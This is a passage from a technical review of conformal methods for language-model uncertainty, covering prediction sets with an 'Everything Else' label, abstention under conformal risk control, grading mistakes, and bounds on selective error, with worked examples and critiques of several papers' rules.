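| Task and target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
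|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 60% | 40% (58%) | 38% (68%) | 7% (61%) |
| Shapes, 90% | 77% (88%) | 93% (95%) | 76% (90%) |
| Dates, 70% | 32% (68%) | 51% (78%) | 25% (71%) |
| Dates, 90% | 63% (84%) | 92% (96%) | 72% (90%) |
| GSM8K, 90% | 54% (89%) | 10% (86%) | 0% (89%) |
| GSM8K, 95% | 70% (93%) | 61% (93%) | 16% (95%) |
| GSM8K, 97% | 74% (93%) | 56% (93%) | 48% (96%) |

CPQ's coverage stayed close to the target throughout, and it usually used the label least often. Its lead over the better of the other two methods was largest on GSM8K at 95% and on shapes at 60%, and the paper's main table includes both results. On shapes at 90%, CPQ used the label about as often as Conformal Language Modeling did. On dates, CPQ used it more often, but Conformal Language Modeling fell six points short of the target. How often CPQ used the label also varied between splits. On GSM8K at 95%, the mean was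 16%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

A set with the label always counts as a hit, so the sets without it need a separate check. On shapes at the 90% target, 24% of CPQ's sets had no label, and only 58% of these contained a right answer [(0.90 − 0.76)/0.24]. The figure was also 58% at the 60% target, where the label appeared on only 7% of questions. If CPQ had added the extra labels mainly where the right answer was missing, the remaining sets should have contained a right answer much more often at the 90% target. The comparison is not exact because the number of samples differed between targets, but on dates the figure also changed little, rising from about 59% to 64%.

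In another experiment, the researchers added the two parts of CPQ one at a time, using GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to provoke mistakes. The baseline used a fixed number of samples and a simpler calibration rule. At a 60% target, the label appeared in 16% of the baseline's sets, in 11% with adaptive sampling, and in 4% with the new scores as well. The sets grew from an average of 0.85 named answers to 3.47. At an 80% target, the label rates were 48%, 41% and 40%, so the new scores barely changed the rate.

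CPQ's average set shrank from 3.47 named answers at the 60% target to 1.70 at 80%. This does not quite fit the published rule, under which a higher threshold can only add answers to a set. In the preprint, Noorani and colleagues wrote that CPQ removes other answers when it has to include the "Everything Else" label, which would explain the drop. If the experiments worked that way, the label has to mean any answer at all, including the sampled ones CPQ removed, because otherwise some of the reported hits would be misses.

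The grouping method had little effect on how often the label appeared. With four ways of grouping Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the label appeared in 42% to 44% of sets at the 80% target.

### How well Good–Turing detects a missing answer

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, tested this directly on 29 combinations of open models and question collections. For each question, the model wrote five rewordings and gave ten answers to each. Azizi then measured how well several signals separated questions whose right answer was missing from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a question with a missing answer above one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The target coverage was 90%:

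| Signal | AUROC | Label appears | Right answer missing when it appears | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration step | – | 84.8% | 38% | 98.7% |
| Disagreement within each rewording | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48% | 91.8% |
| Trained detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 57% | 92.4% |

These figures imply that the right answer was missing for roughly a third of the questions. A label placed at random would be needed about a third of the time, so CPQ's 38% is only slightly better. Coverage was well above the target, probably because many questions had the same estimate. When the threshold falls on a tied value, all the tied questions get the label.

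The test may somewhat underrate the Good–Turing estimate, which assumes independent samples from one distribution. Answers to five rewordings of a question do not quite meet that assumption, and the test did not include CPQ's adaptive sampling. But the weak result matches the pattern in CPQ's own experiments. A detector trained on questions with known answers can learn where a model tends to repeat mistakes, which the Good–Turing estimate cannot reveal.

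### The joker symbol

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies Good–Turing to a different kind of unseen answer. In its example, a classifier identifies people from a collection of labelled photographs, but a new photograph may show someone who is not in the collection. The prediction set can include a "joker", a symbol for every label that does not occur in the labelled data. *Conformal Classification with New Labels* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2025) first presented the method as Conformal Good–Turing Classification.

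Without a joker, coverage cannot exceed the share of new photographs that show people already in the collection.

The wrapper tests the hypothesis that the label is new, and leaves out the joker only if it can reject this hypothesis. It uses a conformal p-value, a number that is unlikely to be small when the hypothesis is true. The simplest version is

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1),

where M₁ is the number of labels that occur exactly once among the n labelled examples. If the new label really is new, then M₁ + 1 labels occur once among all n + 1 examples. By exchangeability, any of the n + 1 examples could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one has such a label is exactly this fraction. The probability that the label is new and the p-value is at most u is therefore no more than u.

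With 999 photographs and 29 people who appear once, the p-value is 0.03. It is the same for every new photograph, so the wrapper either always includes the joker or never does. A better version replaces M₁ with the number of once-only photographs that look at least as familiar as the new one. If the new photograph looks more familiar than all 29, the p-value falls to 0.001. A model trained on people who appear at least twice measures familiarity.

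A second test checks the opposite hypothesis, that the label is already in the data. The two tests lead to three kinds of set:

- If only the hypothesis of a new label fails, the set contains ordinary labels without the joker.
- If only the hypothesis of a known label fails, the set contains the joker alone.
- In all other cases, the set contains ordinary labels and the joker.

The designer divides α among the two tests and the ordinary prediction set. With α = 0.1, for example, the three might get 0.03, 0.01 and 0.06. The total error is at most the sum, but it can be much lower, so the sets may be larger than necessary. Xie and colleagues choose the division by cross-validation. This worked in their experiments, but the formal guarantee does not cover it.

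In a test on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, the target coverage was 80%. The method's sets met this target with between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs, while ordinary conformal sets fell below it when there were few labelled photographs.

### What carries over to free text

The joker counts right labels across many examples, whereas CPQ counts the model's answers to one question, so a model's repeated wrong answers cannot distort the joker's count. But the count is useful only when right answers recur. Almost every question in a trivia collection has its own answer, so M₁ is close to n, the simple p-value is close to 1, and the joker would appear in almost every prediction set. The method could work for questions with recurring answers, such as which of a company's products a customer is describing.

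The test itself does carry over if the wrapper counts failed calibration questions instead of labels that occur once. Give each question an answerability score, and compute

(1 + number of failed calibration questions that look at least as answerable)/(n + 1).

By the same exchangeability argument, a wrapper that omits "Everything Else" only when this number is at most 0.05 will wrongly omit it on at most 5% of all questions. With 99 calibration questions, the wrapper can omit the label if at most four of the failures look as answerable as the new question.

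When CPQ's threshold is at least 1, its calibration is equivalent to this test, with all of α as the allowance and a low missing mass as the sign that a question is answerable. A designer can therefore keep the calibration and replace the missing mass with a better score, such as one from a trained detector like Azizi's.

CPQ applies the same large penalty to every use of the label. Xie and colleagues count every joker as one more member of the set, but add a separate penalty only when the right label was already in the data. For free text, the equivalent of such an unnecessary joker is a label on a question whose sample already contains a right answer. In Azizi's test, about 62% of the labels from CPQ's calibration step were unnecessary, compared with 43% of those from the trained detector.

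## Limiting wrong answers across all questions

Many users want one answer instead of a set, and would accept "I don't know" when the model is unsure. A wrapper can give the model's answer when a confidence score reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. This can limit the joint error, which is the share of all questions that the wrapper answers incorrectly. If it receives 1,000 questions, abstains on 600 and answers 80 of the other 400 incorrectly, its joint error is 8%.

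Raising the threshold never increases the joint error. The threshold only determines whether the user sees the model's answer, so raising it can turn a wrong answer into an abstention, but never the reverse. But the selective error, the share of wrong answers among the answers given (20% in this example), can rise, because a higher threshold also removes right answers.

An abstention never counts as an error, so a wrapper that always abstains has a joint error of zero and satisfies any limit. The guarantee therefore means little without the abstention rate. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that users need to know how reliable the model's answers are when it gives them, because they can already see whether it has answered. The joint error is more useful to an operator who has to deal with every wrong answer and wants to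 limit their total number.

### Agreement among samples as confidence

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, measure confidence by how often a model repeats its answer. A model that knows an answer tends to give it every time, while its guesses tend to vary. The version they tested works as follows:

1. Ask the model the question at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next word. This gives the main answer.
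2. Draw ten more answers at a temperature of 0.9, which lets them vary.
3. Show the model the question, the main answer and one of the ten others, and ask how similar the two answers are on a scale from 0 to 10. Repeat this for all ten, and count the ratings above a cutoff. This number is the match count.
4. Give the main answer if the match count reaches the threshold. Otherwise say "I don't know".

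The model is given the question when it compares answers, so it can recognise that "1pm to 4pm" agrees with a paragraph that reaches the same conclusion. The full version of the method compares every pair of answers and returns the answer with the most matches, but this takes many more model calls.

The expected match count is a score that takes less compute because it needs only one comparison prompt. The prompt contains the main answer and all ten others, and the model outputs how many of the others agree with the main one. The wrapper then averages the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This requires access to the model's probabilities, but the score can take fractional values, which allows a finer choice of threshold.

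### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never increases as the wrapper becomes more cautious. For the joint error, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. Let W(λ) be the number of calibration questions to which the wrapper gives a wrong answer at threshold λ. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold for which

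(W(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here α limits the joint error. The added 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the new question. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the rule allows at most nine wrong answers. Suppose the calibration results are:

| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 40 | 40% |
| 6 | 50 | 16 | 32% |
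| 7 | 39 | 12 | 31% |
| 8 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 9 | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 11 (always abstain) | 0 | 0 | – |

The wrapper requires eight matches. It gives wrong answers to 9% of all calibration questions, which is 30% of the questions it answers. A user who takes "at most 10% error" to mean that at most 10% of the given answers are wrong would trust them far too much.

The published formula also allows fractional thresholds, and it uses the lower end of the range that satisfies the rule. In this example, every threshold just above 7 has the same effect as 8, so the lower end of the range is 7 itself, which gives 12 wrong answers. Choosing from a list of whole numbers avoids the problem.

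### Why the limit holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues is short. For the 99-question example, it goes as follows:

1. Add the new question to the 99 calibration questions, and imagine that we know the right answers to all 100.
2. Find the lowest threshold at which the wrapper gives at most ten wrong answers to the 100 questions. Call it the ideal threshold.
3. The wrapper's actual threshold allows at most nine wrong answers to the 99 calibration questions, and so at most ten to all 100. It is therefore at least as high as the ideal threshold.
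4. Raising a threshold never creates a wrong answer. If the wrapper gives a wrong answer to the new question at its actual threshold, it would also do so at the ideal one.
5. The ideal threshold depends on which 100 questions there are, but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is among the ten or fewer wrong ones is at most 10%.

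The same steps work for any n and α, with α(n+1) in place of ten. If α(n+1) is less than 1, no threshold satisfies the rule, so the wrapper has to abstain on every question.

In step 4, the proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the rule can exceed its limit by almost any amount.

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one calibration sample

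Like the coverage guarantee, the 10% limit applies to the average over calibration samples, so a single wrapper's long-run joint error may be higher. If the scores are distinct and the model makes enough mistakes, this error varies between calibration samples in the same way as the miss rate of ordinary prediction sets.

A designer who wants protection against an unlucky sample can again use the stricter Clopper–Pearson bound, so that the limit holds for at least 95% of calibration samples. As with SAFER's sampling budgets, trying several thresholds does not weaken this guarantee. The stricter bound makes the system abstain more often, but the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 800 calibration questions, the bound allows about 65 wrong answers, compared with 79 under the ordinary rule.

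The ordinary rule also has this stronger kind of guarantee, but with a looser limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive a formula which implies that, for at least 95% of calibration samples, the joint error is at most 21.4% with 99 questions and 13.8% with 1,000.

### Results with Gemini Pro

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, a 2023 Google model far weaker than current ones. They used 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which have short answers, and 4,000 Temporal Sequences puzzles about when a person could have gone somewhere, given the rest of their day. Gemini Pro often answered the puzzles with a paragraph of reasoning. The researchers kept a fifth of each dataset for testing and repeated the calibration ten times on random samples of the rest. They compared the two match counts with the log probability of the main answer.

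The results with the largest calibration samples were:

| Questions and α | Measure | Match count | Expected match count | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | Joint error | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| | Abstention rate | 41% | 33% | 61% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.10 | Joint error | 6.5% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| | Abstention rate | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| TriviaQA, 0.10 | Joint error | 0% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
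| | Abstention rate | 100% | 65% | 54% |
| TriviaQA, 0.20 | Joint error | 13.4% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| | Abstention rate | 14% | 12% | 37% |

Every average joint error was below its limit. On TriviaQA with α = 0.20, the error was about 14% on the test questions but close to 20% on the calibration questions, probably because the 200 test questions happened to be easier.

On Temporal Sequences, both match counts required much less abstention than log probability did. An answer's log probability falls as the answer gets longer, whether or not the answer is right, so it is a poor guide to correctness when answers vary in length. On TriviaQA, the match counts did better than log probability at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one.

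The added 1 in the rule made a large difference with small calibration samples. With 20 TriviaQA questions and α = 0.10, the expected match count had an average joint error of 12.5% without this correction and 6.4% with it. At α = 0.05, the rule needs at least 19 calibration questions, so the wrapper always abstained on Temporal Sequences when it had 10 or 15.

The paper also reports that two methods with high-probability guarantees abstained about as often as the ordinary rule. Some of those results cannot come from the paper's formulas. For one of the methods, the upper bound on the joint error is 34% even if the wrapper makes no mistakes on ten calibration questions. It should therefore always abstain at α = 0.10, but the paper's table shows it abstaining on 0.4% of the Temporal Sequences questions.

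A wrapper must abstain on some questions when the model's error rate without it is above α. Each abstention removes at most one wrong answer, so the abstention rate must be at least the model's error rate minus α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives a slightly higher minimum for the selective error. In that paper, five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answered an average of 44% of TriviaQA questions wrong, with only exact matches to the answer key counted as right. A wrapper around a model with that error rate would have to abstain on at least 34% of questions to limit the joint error to 10%. Gemini Pro answered only about 20% of the TriviaQA test questions wrong, so its minimum was about 10%. Most of its abstentions at α = 0.10 were therefore due to scores that did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

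### Deciding which answers are correct

To count wrong answers, the wrapper needs a match rule, which compares each answer with the answer key. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues considered three ways of measuring similarity:

- Recall is the share of words in the key that also appear in the answer.
- The F1 score combines recall with the share of words in the answer that appear in the key, so it penalises long answers.
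- A language model can rate the similarity of the answer and the key from 0 to 10.

The researchers checked these measures by hand on 100 answers from each dataset. On TriviaQA, accepting answers with a recall of at least 0.5 led to no mistakes. On Temporal Sequences, where many answers were long, using the F1 score led to 45 mistakes and using recall led to 13. The researchers therefore had Gemini Pro rate how similar its own answers were to the answer key and accepted ratings of 7 or more, which led to four mistakes.

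A match rule can break the guarantee by accepting a wrong answer, because the wrapper then misses a real error. Rejecting a right answer doesn't threaten the guarantee, but the wrapper counts an error that did not occur and will abstain more often than necessary. The true number of errors is therefore at most the number of answers the rule rejects plus the number of wrong answers it accepts.

Raising the cutoff for similarity can only reduce the number of wrong answers that the rule accepts, so conformal risk control can set this cutoff too. People check a separate sample of answers by hand. The designer then chooses the lowest cutoff for which

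(wrong answers accepted + 1)/(answers checked + 1)

is at most a chosen allowance. (The formula printed in the paper counts all the answers that the rule rejects, which does not fit the surrounding argument.) With no mistakes in 100 answers, the allowance can be as low as 1/101, or about one percentage point. With four, it is 5/101, or about five points.

The guarantee for users is the sum of the two limits. On Temporal Sequences, a measured limit of 10% means the true joint error is at most about 15%. With α = 0.05, the true limit is about 10%, half of which is the allowance for possible grading mistakes. A designer who wants a true limit of 5% would need a more reliable match rule or have to check more answers by hand to justify a smaller allowance.

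### Random and systematic grading mistakes

Random grading mistakes usually make a wrapper more cautious. Suppose that at some threshold it answers 60 of the 99 calibration questions, 51 of them correctly. If a careless grader gets one grade in ten wrong, about five right answers are marked wrong and one wrong answer is marked right. The wrapper then counts about 13 errors instead of nine and has to raise its threshold. This happens whenever more than half of the given answers are right.

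Experiments with related guarantees show that wrong calibration grades can greatly increase abstention. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reversed randomly chosen calibration grades on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. With 10% of grades reversed, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 9%, and no run exceeded the error limit. *IntroConformal* (2026) found the same pattern for claims about images, where reversing 15% of grades raised abstention from 25% to 77%. In *SCOPE* (2026), which applies a similar method to language models that judge which of two answers is better, the error stayed below the 10% limit with up to 20% of grades reversed, but the models decided fewer cases.

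Systematic grading mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they can hide errors. If a match rule accepts half of all wrong answers, nine recorded errors mean there were about 18 real ones, and a 10% limit on measured errors allows a true joint error of about 20%. A grading model could introduce this bias by accepting wrong answers that sound plausible. *IntroConformal* warns that biased grades could lead to too low a threshold, but its experiment tests only random grading mistakes.

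*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a grading model against human grades. The model searches the web when its confidence is low and refers the answer to a person if its confidence is still low after the search. With high probability over calibration samples, the error rate among the answers it grades itself is below a chosen limit.

### When the model agrees with itself on a wrong answer

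Agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Estimates of the missing mass have the same weakness. The limit on the joint error still holds, because calibration counts these mistakes like any others, but the wrapper has to abstain on more questions to meet it.

In the extreme case of TriviaQA with α = 0.10, the match-count wrapper abstained on every question in all but a few runs, which used smaller calibration samples. Requiring all ten samples to agree was the strictest threshold short of total abstention. The averages imply that, of all test questions, the wrapper still answered about 81% at this threshold and got about 12% wrong.

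The wrapper could break ties by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each match count. It could then withhold only some of the answers on which all ten samples agree. On questions like the test questions, withholding a random sixth of these answers would reduce the joint error from 12% to 10%, and the wrapper would abstain on about 33% of questions instead of all of them. The guarantee would still hold because the random number is part of the score.

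The expected match count had few ties, but it ranked answers poorly at this strict limit. Using it, the wrapper abstained on 65% of questions, and about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong. This is close to Gemini Pro's error rate on all the test questions, so abstaining at random would have worked about as well. With log probability, about 14% of the answers given were wrong.

Newer open models make similar mistakes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It used 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. The assistants gave wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 on 2.5% to 9.3% of the questions, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% for the original models. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each of these questions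 from the assistants, 68.4% of the mistakes recurred identically.

They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The chance that it ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one was 0.78 for the original models but only 0.51 for the assistants, hardly better than chance. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistent ones.

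A designer can replace agreement with another confidence score, such as one from a trained detector like Azizi's, without changing the proof, as long as the score was not fitted to the calibration questions. If the new score ranks repeated mistakes below right answers, the wrapper can answer more questions under the same limit on the joint error.

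## Limiting the error rate among the answers given

A limit on the joint error leaves open what share of the answers given are wrong. That share is the selective error:

selective error = joint error / share of questions answered.

Some papers call it the selection-conditioned error rate or, more loosely, the false discovery rate.

### Why a ratio is harder to control

The selective error can rise as the threshold tightens. In the earlier example, it rose when the wrapper required ten matches instead of nine, because the change withheld seven right answers but only two wrong ones. If the wrapper answers nothing, the selective error is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

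A wrapper can always meet a limit on the joint error by abstaining more, but there may be no threshold that meets a limit on the selective error. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found this with open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many wrong answers and many right ones had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate them. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, wrappers that used entropy alone could get the selective error below 15% only by answering almost no questions. Adding a probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right, let the wrappers meet stricter limits. By itself, the probe ranked Qwen's answers better than semantic entropy did, but Llama's worse.

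The limit on selective error can be stated without a ratio by assigning a loss of 1−α to each wrong answer, −α to each right answer, and zero to each abstention. If the wrapper answers at all, its selective error is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most zero. With α = 0.1, nine right answers offset one wrong one. But raising the threshold lowers this loss when it withholds a wrong answer and raises it when it withholds a right one. The proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, so it does not apply here.

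### An upper bound for one threshold

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead:

1. For each calibration question, record the model's answer, an uncertainty score, and whether the answer is right.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted answers, m, and the wrong ones among them, w.
3. From these two counts, compute the upper bound on the error rate, as SAFER does for sampling failures, with δ = 5%.
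4. Choose the loosest threshold with an upper bound of at most α.

For a threshold fixed in advance, the bound is at or above the true selective error for at least 95% of calibration samples. This holds if the questions are drawn independently from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

If none of the m accepted answers is wrong, the bound is the error rate R that solves

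(1−R)^m = 0.05, so R = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

This is 10.1% for 28 answers and 9.8% for 29. Certifying a selective error of at most 10% therefore takes 29 accepted answers without a mistake, and certifying 5% takes 59. Every mistake raises the number. COIN can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simpler formula but requires far more answers:

| Mistakes among accepted answers | Clopper–Pearson, 10% limit | Clopper–Pearson, 5% limit | Hoeffding, 10% limit | Hoeffding, 5% limit |
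|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 150 | 600 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 170 | 639 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 188 | 677 |

These are accepted answers, not calibration questions. A wrapper that answers 30% of questions needs about 97 calibration questions to get 29 accepted answers.

One mistake in a small sample can prevent certification. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sets one limit on how often a model answers unanswerable questions and another on how often it answers answerable ones wrongly. With Qwen2.5-3B, one of the 28 accepted questions was unanswerable. That is less than 4%, but the upper bound on the rate was 16%, just above the 15% limit.

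### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Suppose the uncertainty score is pure noise and the true selective error is just above 10% at every threshold, so certifying any threshold at 10% is a mistake. A designer who tests only the threshold that accepts 29 answers falsely certifies it if all 29 happen to be right, which has a probability of 4.7%. A designer who tries every threshold gets a second chance to certify falsely at 46 answers with one wrong, a third at 61 with two wrong, and so on. The probability of a false certification is 7.2% after two chances and 11.5% after five, when the wrapper has accepted 89 answers.

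The designer can correct for this by fixing K thresholds in advance and using δ/K in place of δ for each, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 10% then takes 57 answers without a mistake instead of 29. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this increase. The designer fixes the order of the thresholds in advance, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The designer can also choose the threshold with one part of the data and certify it with another, as in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*.

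COIN's printed rule is a form of fixed-sequence testing, because it accepts a threshold only if all stricter ones also pass. But the sequence starts with thresholds that accept a single answer. Even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so the test fails at once and the wrapper never answers. COIN did answer questions in the experiments, so the program probably looked for the loosest threshold that passed on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that no correction is necessary because the selective error typically rises, or at least does not fall, as the threshold loosens. This does not justify searching all thresholds, because in the pure-noise example the true error never falls either, and the search still makes too many false certifications.

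*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the same two bounds. Its proof covers a fixed list of thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, but its algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou call this fixed-sequence testing, although the algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. A designer can repair both methods by using a pilot sample to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough answers, and then stopping at the first failure.

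### Experiments with confidence bounds

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Their uncertainty score was semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question. They split each dataset in half for calibration and testing, and repeated this 100 times. The TriviaQA results for five of the models with the Clopper–Pearson bound were:

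| Model | Error without abstention | Selective error, 5% limit | Right answers kept, 5% limit | Calibrations without a threshold, 5% limit | Selective error, 10% limit | Right answers kept, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 of 100 | 8.6% | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 of 100 | 8.6% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 3.7% | 39% | 4 of 100 | 9.1% | 83% |
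| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 | 9.0% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 | 8.8% | 100% |

At the 5% limit, the wrapper kept more of Llama's right answers than of Qwen2.5-14B's, although Llama made more mistakes overall. Semantic entropy evidently separated right from wrong answers better for Llama than for Qwen. With the Hoeffding bound at the same limit, the wrapper never found a threshold for six of the seven models.

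The paper calls the "right answers kept" figures "power" and defines them as the share of all questions that are answered, but that definition does not fit the results. For Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA with a 25% limit, it would mean that about 97% of the withheld answers were wrong, while random guessing among the five options is wrong only 80% of the time. The figures make sense as the share of right answers kept, which is how the COIN paper uses "power".

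The 5.7% for Vicuna-7B comes from the single calibration that returned a threshold. Vicuna-13B got a threshold in 14 of 100 calibrations on CommonsenseQA, and its selective error in those averaged 5.5%, also above the limit. Neither result contradicts the guarantee, which allows five bad thresholds in 100 calibrations and counts a calibration without a threshold as a success. If only 14 calibrations return a threshold, five bad ones would be more than a third of the thresholds available for use.

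### Smaller margins with a linear loss

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, calibrate the linear loss directly. LEC (linear expectation constraints) accepts the loosest threshold for which

wrong accepted answers + 1 ≤ α × accepted answers.

A 10% limit requires ten accepted answers without a mistake, or 20 with one. A 5% limit requires 20 without a mistake. The smaller margin lets the wrapper answer more questions. On TriviaQA with a 10% limit, LEC kept 60% of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers, compared with 52% for the Clopper–Pearson bound and 39% for Hoeffding. Its selective error averaged 9.9% over 500 random splits, just under the limit.

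Wang and colleagues state that, for any number of calibration questions, an answer accepted by LEC is wrong with probability at most α, averaged over calibration samples. The noise example shows that this is not true in general. Suppose the score is pure noise and the model is wrong on 12% of questions. Then 12% of accepted answers are wrong at any threshold. With α = 0.1, LEC returns a threshold at least when the ten most confident calibration answers are all right. This happens 28% of the time, so the wrapper does answer questions, and its selective error is 12%, above the stated limit of 10%.

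No other calibration rule can avoid this problem, because any calibration results that lead a wrapper to answer could also come, by chance, from a model that is wrong too often. Only a wrapper that never answers could meet such a guarantee for every model and every score. A guarantee based on a confidence bound can be met because it allows for unlucky results in up to 5% of calibrations.

LEC also works with two models. The wrapper passes a question to the second model if the first is too uncertain, and abstains if both are. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% error limit, Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B alone answered 33.4%, and the pair answered 33.9%. Calibrating each model separately did not keep the pair's error within the limit. One likely reason is that the second model receives only questions on which the first was too uncertain, so a threshold calibrated on all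 questions is too loose for it.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use the same loss but claim only an asymptotic guarantee: the selective error is at most α in the limit as the number of calibration questions grows, provided that the share of questions answered does not shrink to zero. For each threshold, their method takes the highest average calibration loss at that threshold or any stricter one, and adds (1−α)/(n+1). It then chooses the loosest threshold for which the total is at most zero. Checking the stricter thresholds prevents the method from choosing a threshold that passes only by chance.

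The printed rule has the same problem as COIN's. The strictest threshold accepts one answer, which lowers the average loss by at most α/n. With α = 0.15, this is too little to offset the added 0.85/(n+1), so the strictest threshold fails and every looser one fails with it. The rule could work only if about six of the most confident answers had the same score. Scores in the main experiments rarely tie, so the program must have used a different version of the rule.

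Lin and Dong tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CoQA and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the four combinations, the results with a 15% limit and 100 random splits were:

| Method | Selective error | Questions answered | Splits above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 16.5% | 61% | 66% |
| LEC | 14.7% | 56% | 22% |
| Lin and Dong | 14.1% | 52% | 10% |
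| Clopper–Pearson bound | 12.1% | 45% | 2% |
| Hoeffding bound | 10.6% | 39% | 0.25% |

In the first row, the designer picks the loosest threshold with a calibration error of at most 15%. The average test error still exceeds the limit, because this search favours thresholds that look better on the calibration questions than they are. With Lin and Dong's method on CoQA, increasing the calibration set from 100 to 1,500 questions cut the share of splits whose test error exceeded the limit from 26% to 12%.

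### A bound from Bayes' rule

Xu and colleagues reverse the procedure. The designer chooses the share of questions to answer, and the method calculates a lower bound on how many of those answers are right. It starts from Bayes' rule:

P(right, given answered) = P(answered, given right) × P(right) / P(answered).

If a wrapper answers 50% of questions, keeps 75% of the right answers, and uses a model that is right 60% of the time, then 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 90% of its answers are right. The formula always holds, so the guarantee depends on the three numbers that go into it.

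The guarantee on the share of questions answered is valid because the threshold is an ordinary conformal threshold on uncertainty scores. If no two scores are equal, the probability of answering lies between the chosen share and that share plus 1/(n+1), by the usual ranking argument.

The share of correct answers kept is less certain, because it is an estimate without a conformal guarantee. If the designer fixed this share in advance, conformal prediction would give a threshold that achieves it, because a new question that the model answers correctly is exchangeable with the calibration questions it answered correctly. But the method sets the threshold first and then estimates the share from the same calibration questions. If c calibration answers are correct and r of them pass the threshold, the estimate is r/(c+1).

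The estimate of the model's accuracy has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues set P(right) equal to c/n, the accuracy on the calibration questions, and justify this by exchangeability. But exchangeability makes the two equal only on average, and c/n can be too high or too low in any one sample.

Suppose that the model answers 60 of 99 calibration questions correctly and that the wrapper accepts 50 answers, of which 45 are right. The bound is

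(45/61) × (60/99) / (0.50 + 0.01) = 87.7%.

The number of right answers, c, almost cancels out, leaving a value about two percentage points below 45/50, the accuracy of the accepted calibration answers. For five mistakes in 50 answers, the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies an accuracy of only about 80%.

Suppose again that the score is pure noise and the model is right 60% of the time, so 60% of the accepted answers are right. With 99 calibration questions and half of them accepted, the calculated lower bound on accuracy is above 60%, and therefore false, for about 45% of calibration samples. The bound averages about 58% across calibration samples, so it looks valid when researchers average over many splits. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above the bound at a wide range of thresholds, but this does not show how often the bound fails for a single wrapper.

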